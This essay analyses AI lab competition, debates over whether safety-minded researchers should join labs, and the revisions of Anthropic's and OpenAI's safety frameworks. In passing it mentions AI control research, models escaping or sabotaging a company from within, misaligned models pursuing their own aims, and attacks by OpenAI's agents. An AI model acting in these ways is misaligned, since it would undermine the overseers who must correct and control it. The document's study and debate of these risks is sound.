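Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three promise stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous capabilities reach a set level.

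One would expect this order of events if Anthropic's rivals were copying it. But METR, which introduced the idea, wanted every lab to adopt it, and the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The Seoul pledge came days after Google DeepMind's framework. *Two Anthropics*, an offshoot of a long profile of Amodei, makes the general point that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rival labs ended up with similar frameworks.

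OpenAI's framework is probably the strongest evidence for imitation, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and before any law required one. Testimony from OpenAI staff that they acted because of Anthropic, or that they were losing recruits to it, would be stronger. Frameworks that labs have published since January 2026 are weaker evidence, because SB 53 now obliges the largest developers to have one. Amodei could fairly claim some credit for that too, since Anthropic supported the law, but a legal duty works differently from competition for staff.

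System cards spread too, though Anthropic did not start them. Researchers at Google proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic released a model card for Claude 2 that July. OpenAI was then the leading company, so the episode fits Amodei's view that others follow the leader. It also suggests that the leader need not have a special reputation for safety.

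It is hard to say which lab copied the other on outside testing. In early 2023 the team that later became METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude at about the same time. The more demanding version, in which evaluators work inside the company, has a clearer origin. Anthropic committed to it in mid-September 2026. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that prompted the "second place" comment, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The accord came about two weeks after his essay, so officials may well have been considering the idea already. If they did take it from Anthropic, the practice spread through the government rather than through the market.

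Karpf reports that Amodei's rivals Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to his September essay, which required no sacrifice. In November OpenAI went further and published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before later stages of training. It had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, says that labs guard few facts more closely than their pretraining losses.

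Zarkesh hopes the figures will help labs agree on a way to measure and limit the pace of progress, but acknowledges that OpenAI may favour this measure because it would serve its own interests. Pretraining loss is also only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Still, this looks like a lab other than Anthropic making a sacrifice to take a first step that others could follow.

### Two races at once

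Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is running two races. It is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and its rivals feel pressure to join both. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how safe the "top" is, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

Even if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices faithfully, the effect on overall risk depends on how well those practices work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the industry has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's presence at the front adds five percentage points by speeding everybody up. If the practices it spreads then halve the resulting 25% risk, it falls to 12.5%, and the world is better off with Anthropic in it. If they cut it by only a tenth, the risk is 22.5%, which is higher than it would have been without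 Anthropic.

The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect good management and moderate caution to be enough for much more powerful ones.

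Zarkesh says Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, giving Chinese labs stronger models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. This is one former employee's judgement, with no measurement behind it, but it agrees with Amodei's admission that a leader accelerates the field.

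Anthropic justifies being ahead partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. If the race to the top succeeds, Anthropic's rivals will become more careful and that justification will weaken. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, and says its distrust of them and of China has already made cooperation harder.

Nate Soares, who signed the *MisAnthropic Statement*, makes a moral version of the complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is right for someone to build a technology that threatens everyone because they can do it more safely than their competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

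The best reply to Mowshowitz is that other companies would be racing anyway. Anthropic is therefore responsible only for how much it has sped up the race, and that should be weighed against the improvements it has brought about at other companies. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, says in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

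The highest safety standard among the labs can also rise. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh counts all three as meaningful sacrifices. Amodei has at least tried to change the circumstances, as Soares demands, by calling for government limits on the pace of AI, although the leaked bill made that attempt look less serious.

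This reply defends Anthropic's existence reasonably well, but it is weaker on whether the company needs to be in front. Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can run the race to the top from second place or joint first. In October Amodei said the forces behind it were "hugely more effective" at the frontier, but a company can be at the frontier without leading. In his November footnote he says only that the strategy works less powerfully from behind. To justify staying ahead, he would have to show that the influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back outweighs what the world would gain from a slower race, and he estimates neither when he sets out the tension.

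## The case for staying inside, and what happened when people left

Many people who work on safety at AI labs agree with critics that the race is dangerous. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained frankly why he was joining a lab anyway, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He was leaving a large grant-maker to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself could well play an important part in that. He also believes that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them from building it. One commenter said the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

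### Why worried people take the jobs

The most practical reason to work inside a lab is access. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team posted a list of reasons for and against joining on LessWrong, with unreleased models, computing power and skilled colleagues near the top. It is hard to test a model for dangerous abilities without having it. A commenter added that some teams at Microsoft used to have the equivalent of two V100 chips, which is less than a student can rent, while a lab researcher can run many small experiments as well as big ones.

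Access is a weaker reason to stay inside a lab than it used to be, at least for testing. METR and Apollo Research test frontier models from outside, and Anthropic now gives METR's staff much of the access an employee would have. Good ideas also come from outside the labs. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered "AI control", which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and the labs later adopted it.

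Insiders may also have influence when the lab makes a decision. An outsider's research helps only if somebody at the lab reads it, believes it and changes their plans, whereas a member of the safety team can make their case in person. Amodei says that years before he founded Anthropic, he faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the technology.

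That argument sounds best at a lab with conscientious leaders, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood applied it to a bad one in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a lab in a great hurry, whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the danger of a model working against them. Ten employees do take it seriously, and Shlegeris wrote that "ten is much better than zero." They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and very little political capital, so their safety measures must use few resources and must not slow down anyone else's work. Within those limits, they could collect evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape, and study how to make models trustworthy.

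The people who replied were less hopeful. One thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody else's job harder, though checking on the company's internal AI systems after the fact might come close. The same commenter doubted that ten typical safety researchers would achieve much. A former OpenAI employee wrote that many policies safety staff had pushed for, their own included, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged performance, and were useful mainly as costly signals. This is one person's judgement, but it comes from a former insider and resembles Remmelt Ellen's complaint about ceremonial jobs.

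Another reply came from someone who has talked to many people who left AI companies. This person usually advises safety staff to stay if their company has very few of them, but said this doesn't apply to Anthropic, where plenty of others would try to put sensible precautions in place. If so, the case for staying is strongest at labs with very few safety staff, which are the labs safety-minded people least want to work for.

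The remaining argument is about speaking out. Labs increasingly use models internally before the public hears of them, so employees will probably be the first to see a serious danger. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could publish. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish freely on anything else as long as he speaks only for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says that if he couldn't write as he wants, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

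Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), was just as hesitant when he joined in early 2023. He said things were heating up and he wanted to be closer to the action. He conceded that Anthropic's work on capabilities "absolutely has negative externalities", such as more competition between labs. But he was pessimistic about AI and thought pessimists should be willing to take high-variance bets. He has since called Anthropic "very good", but told readers to bear in mind that he works there.

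A commenter on the LessWrong list thought the main reason for joining a lab was that it offered more money and status than the alternatives. Carlsmith worries about these incentives too, and plans to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit and see his shares lose value. He also expects his colleagues to influence his views, and doesn't promise to resist if they persuade him.

### Rogero's objections

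Joe Rogero accepts that somebody should be in a position to sound the alarm, but he doubts that a new recruit would be much help. He expects labs to keep their most important secrets among senior staff, some of whom already say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. An employee can also sound the alarm only once, because even if the law stops the company from firing whistleblowers, the company can still move them away from sensitive research. Employees therefore have a reason to wait for a better moment, perhaps until it is too late. They also need clear evidence, but Rogero doubts that there will be a single obvious tipping point, and what looks damning to an insider may mean little to a politician.

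He is harsher about the idea that a recruit could influence a lab. He says the recruit would have to win a powerful position without absorbing the company's outlook, push the whole organisation against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash. He thinks the safety-minded people who left OpenAI had already tried this and lost.

Shlegeris could accept most of that, because his ten employees are trying to make whatever the company builds less likely to cause a catastrophe, not to slow the company down. Rogero's deeper objection is that no lab is on track to align superintelligence and that one more researcher won't change this. A commenter in a similar debate complained that people who argue against lab jobs tend to obscure this premise. They present their advice as common sense for anyone worried about extinction, but it depends on a very pessimistic view of technical research that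 many worried people don't share.

### Comparing one hire with the next

Someone deciding whether to take a safety job needs to know what would happen if they turned it down, and usually somebody else would take it. Much of the argument mistakenly asks instead whether the job does good or harm overall.

Let *w* be the risk that a candidate's work would remove, and *c* the risk that their presence would add by reassuring people. Let *w′* and *c′* be the same quantities for the person the lab would hire instead. By taking the job, the candidate reduces risk by

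(*w* − *w′*) − (*c* − *c′*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate for a safety job would remove 3 units of risk and add 5 by reassuring people. If the job would otherwise stay empty, taking it adds 2 units of risk overall. But if the next applicant would remove only 2 units and reassure people just as well, refusing the job leaves the reassurance in place and the risk one unit higher than if the candidate had accepted. In that case the candidate should take the job, even though filling it does net harm.

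This result depends on *c* and *c′* being equal, which is plausible for a junior engineer unknown outside the company but much less so for Carlsmith, who had written about AI risk in public for years. He recognises that his move could signal more approval of Anthropic than he feels, and says he wrote the post partly to prevent this. The post is a good defence against safety-washing, because a careful reader will not come away with a false impression. It does less to prevent moral cover, because someone might reasonably think better of a lab that a person with such grave doubts was willing to work for. Carlsmith admits that there is "some signal" in his choice, since he would be less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors.

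Commenters have also disagreed about how much cover this kind of research provides. One argued that most people find worrying about extinction so strange that a company could buy goodwill far more cheaply in other ways. Another replied that many talented machine-learning researchers, whom the labs want to hire, do take the worry seriously.

The difference between *w* and *w′* may also be small. According to the LessWrong list, far more people want to join lab safety teams than the labs can take, so the runner-up could be nearly as good. In that case the candidate's choice changes little at the lab, and the decision depends on what the candidate would do elsewhere. Rogero thinks there is urgent, neglected work in policy. But another commenter argued that money for independent safety research is so scarce that a candidate who turns down a lab will either go unfunded or displace somebody else.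 The lab then employs a less worried person, and a more worried person ends up outside the field.

### What if everybody refused?

The obvious reply is that the replacement could refuse too. If a lab has 20 safety posts and 100 credible applicants, the first 80 refusals leave every post filled, and each one after that empties a post. The first 80 people to refuse can each truthfully say that it made no difference, but if all 100 refuse, the lab has no safety team.

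Carlsmith mentions a more theoretical version of this in a footnote. Some decision theorists hold that people who reason alike should choose as if choosing for the whole group, because their decisions tend to match. He doesn't work through what this means for lab jobs, but he does consider whether it means Anthropic should drop out of the race. He thinks it doesn't, because some competitors plan to keep racing whatever anyone else does, and a policy can't bind people who don't reason that way.

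The same problem arises with job applicants. The most worried are the most likely to join a boycott, so those who still apply are probably less worried. A partial boycott could therefore leave the lab with a full safety team that does worse work but looks much the same from outside. A complete boycott would leave no one to replace those who refuse, but it would end the team's safety work along with the moral cover it provides. Whether that would be an improvement depends, as in Ellen's argument, on whether losing the reassurance does more good than losing the research does harm.

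In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do it anyway. He also imagined a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch, each taking a single bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that tiny shares of a large harm still count. This matters for moral cover because no single researcher gives a lab its reputation, though several hundred may. The argument is less useful when anyone who leaves would be replaced, because the villagers gain nothing from one bandit staying at home if another takes the same beans. For those cases, Glover pointed to the side effects of refusing, such as the example it sets.

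Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) separates the question of whether people are complicit from the question of whether they should act. The degree of complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, and what they know and intend. In one of their cases, aid workers in 1994 fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps that organisers of the genocide controlled. Some left in protest and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin allow that a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to go on, if enough depends on the help. On this account, a safety researcher has to show that the work does enough good to justify staying, even if the lab is not innocent.

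### The departures that created Anthropic

Few employees have as much influence inside a lab as Dario Amodei had at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Three years later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust and pursue their own. If that was his experience, a junior researcher seems unlikely to change a lab's direction from within.

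But leaving did not slow OpenAI down either. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by then it had a new competitor, Anthropic. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible company since its founders quit OpenAI. So the founders used their safety credentials to start another company in the race.

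Anthropic's founders kept building AI after they left OpenAI, so their departure doesn't test what happens when people refuse to take part. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, and adds that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where Shlegeris's argument suggests that a few more worried people could do a lot of good. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have behaved better if the founders had stayed.

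### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had far more formal power than any safety team. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Those who voted to remove Altman included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-led its Superalignment team until the company disbanded it the following May.

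Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in dismissing Altman. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

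The evidence is mixed for the common account of this as safety losing to money. The directors never pointed to a particular dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors can do little about safety without accurate information, so her complaint is relevant even if no specific danger prompted the vote.

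The crisis shows that a lab's staff can get their way by threatening to leave together, which supports half of the argument for collective refusal. But the staff used this power to restore the chief executive. They also risked fairly little money by making the threat. Microsoft had promised them work, and many of them stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares, which the turmoil had put in doubt. Staff who refused to build more powerful AI would have to give up money, whereas this threat helped them protect it.

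### The staff letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

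In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) emphasises that the staff who signed the letter wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety.

With so many bosses on the list, signing took little courage, and the signatories asked nothing of their employers that would delay a launch. A lab can even gain some moral cover from such a letter, since its leaders look responsible by asking for a way to slow down while they continue to speed up. Still, the letter partly supports the case for speaking from inside, because outsiders could not have said with the same authority that the labs expected to automate their own research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said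 he signed because the letter helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Common knowledge would also make collective refusal easier, because workers are more likely to act together if they know that their counterparts at rival companies share their fears.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

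Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His work made the models more capable, and he was not on a safety team. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

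The researcher who quit Anthropic asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is the replacement argument. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call the labs' safety work fake. He objected that it is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

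Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports a thread by Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that worry among AI company employees increases with seniority. He said researchers have methods that can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align them.

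Hubinger had given a similar warning in November 2025, when he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* under the username evhub. He had first written it for colleagues at Anthropic. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but was very worried about future ones. Rogero's claim that an employee can sound the alarm only once evidently doesn't apply to opinions, at least at a company that tolerates them. It may still apply to someone who leaks a secret. Coxon reached a large audience even though he wasn't senior and revealed no hidden incident. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as for the resignation of Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. However, attention is easier to get than a change of policy, and Rogero's demand for clear evidence is mostly about changing policy.

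Hubinger and Marks probably made the thread more credible. Nolan points out that researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but that it was new for current employees to back one up. This is decent evidence that staying can give someone a useful voice. But while Hubinger told the public plainly that Anthropic lacks a plan, which is the opposite of safety-washing, he also continued to lend the company his reputation by calling its efforts sincere.

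Coxon's departure is weak evidence of what happens when a safety researcher quits, because it took no safety work away from Anthropic. If the company replaced him with somebody equally good, his leaving did not slow model development either, so any effect had to come from what he said.

On Saturday 12 September, four days after the thread, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down as well. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared, but Amodei was already moving towards that position. He had signed the staff letter in July, and in the essay he attributes his change of mind to developments "over the last few months", namely the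 faster progress since the summer and the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Under the plan he published, Anthropic would keep building.

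## What the safety frameworks promise and how the promises have changed

Most safety frameworks have four parts:

1. A capability threshold, which describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon.
2. A test for whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close.
3. A required safeguard, such as better security against theft.
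4. A consequence if the safeguard isn't ready, usually that the lab may not release the model or train it further.

The fourth part could make a framework binding, but the lab writes all four parts, runs the test, judges the result and can change the document.

### A worked example from 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and defined ASL-3 as the next level of risk.

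For biological weapons, a model reached Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic promised to test for this every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the danger was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. Suppose a test gives its warning at 100 units and the danger starts at 600. A model at 99 units passes and is tested again by 396 units, which is past the warning line but still short of the danger.

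Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect it well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it and governments could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company, world-class experts had to spend at least dozens of hours testing it for each type of threat without getting information that would significantly help with a catastrophic attack.

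If a test gave a warning and the security measures were ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic had to pause and find out whether the test had been set too cautiously. If so, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the danger was real, training had to wait until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock it down and its executives would decide whether to delete it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

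Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Its board could amend them after consulting an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also said it might loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But to avoid a "race to the bottom", it said it would not treat its own model as safe merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous.

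### A pause, or a substitute for one?

People who wanted a pause in AI development disagreed almost at once about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it, defended such policies in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a simple moratorium has no clear condition for ending, whereas an RSP sets out in advance what should make a lab stop and what would let it start again. He also thought governments could later turn the labs' voluntary policies into law.

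Simeon Campos, who ran the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied later that month with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos pointed out that companies in other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. Anthropic had set no such level, and words like "substantially" gave it a lot of leeway. Campos feared that lawmakers would take the policy for adequate risk management and settle for it.

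Both were partly right. Lawmakers built on the labs' frameworks, as Hubinger had hoped. But the claim in his title depended on the promise to pause, which Anthropic later withdrew.

Anthropic had encouraged people to take that promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's proposals on that subject, the company called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

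### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept its own rules and admitted to several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of this had made its models much less safe.

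Version 2.0, published in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and that the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. These are sensible reasons, but in both cases the company relaxed a rule after failing to meet it. Outsiders know about the failures because Anthropic published them, though, which counts against the charge of safety-washing.

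Version 2.0 also broadened the exception that let Anthropic relax its own requirements, and the new wording remained in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its requirements because its own model would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. This came close to the excuse that Anthropic had rejected in 2023.

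In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It said the rule added unnecessary complexity, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups.

The most controversial small change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a government. Anthropic defined these as people with standing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or who could request temporary access.

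Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger. The biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to come from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. The other danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which mostly doesn't depend on theft.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The timing supports him, although it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. The company's reasoning may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. In 2023 Anthropic had justified the standard by saying that a stolen ASL-3 model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and insiders who can reach the weights are obvious potential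 thieves.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, but stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

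Anthropic's main argument was that if one lab paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added that the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, explain a second reason in their analysis of the rewrite, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

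Anthropic had struggled with such a judgement two weeks earlier. Under its old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

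Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note that it also dropped the promise of a written case, though the new Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. As in May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a requirement just as it was about to apply, but this time it had told the public that the threshold was close.

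Two new kinds of document were supposed to make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to reach the new threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is what worries critics most.

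Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a Risk Report won't. They also said the company had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was. They eventually came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep.

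That defence is a good answer to a charge of safety-washing, since the new text gives a more accurate impression of what Anthropic will do. But it is awkward for anyone who cited the policy to defend the company before 2026. If well-informed observers never expected a pause, the promise may have reassured people more than it restrained the company. Williams and Freund also complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only under narrow conditions. They think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

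Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. Version 3.1 added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but Anthropic said this clarified a freedom it already had. Version 3.2 modestly tightened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, again redefined the threshold for AI that automates research. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. If models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, they would have to fit two years of progress into one, which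 is an 81-fold increase.

The threshold excludes cases where AI does much of the research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives little reason to expect that. But this means a lab could depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering its strictest rules.

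### OpenAI's framework and the rival clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up entirely new routes to severe harm. For these models, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

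The change that drew most criticism came in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

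Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The comparison with the old limit exaggerates the change, because that limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new categories describe what a model can do without them. A model with High capabilities under the new system could therefore have counted as medium risk under the old one once safeguards were in place.

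The rival clause does loosen the promises. It makes some sense for a single lab, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. It works badly when several labs have similar clauses, because the least careful lab can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's fourth condition limits the damage, but a lab can satisfy it by being only slightly more careful than a reckless competitor.

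Critics also disliked how vague the safeguards were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, praised the new version for its more sensible structure and for taking seriously the danger of a misaligned model inside the company. But it judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

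OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The old version rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. The company said the risk did not fit its new criteria for severe harm, and that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and restrictions on political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from responsibility.

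In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level and said this required stronger safeguards.

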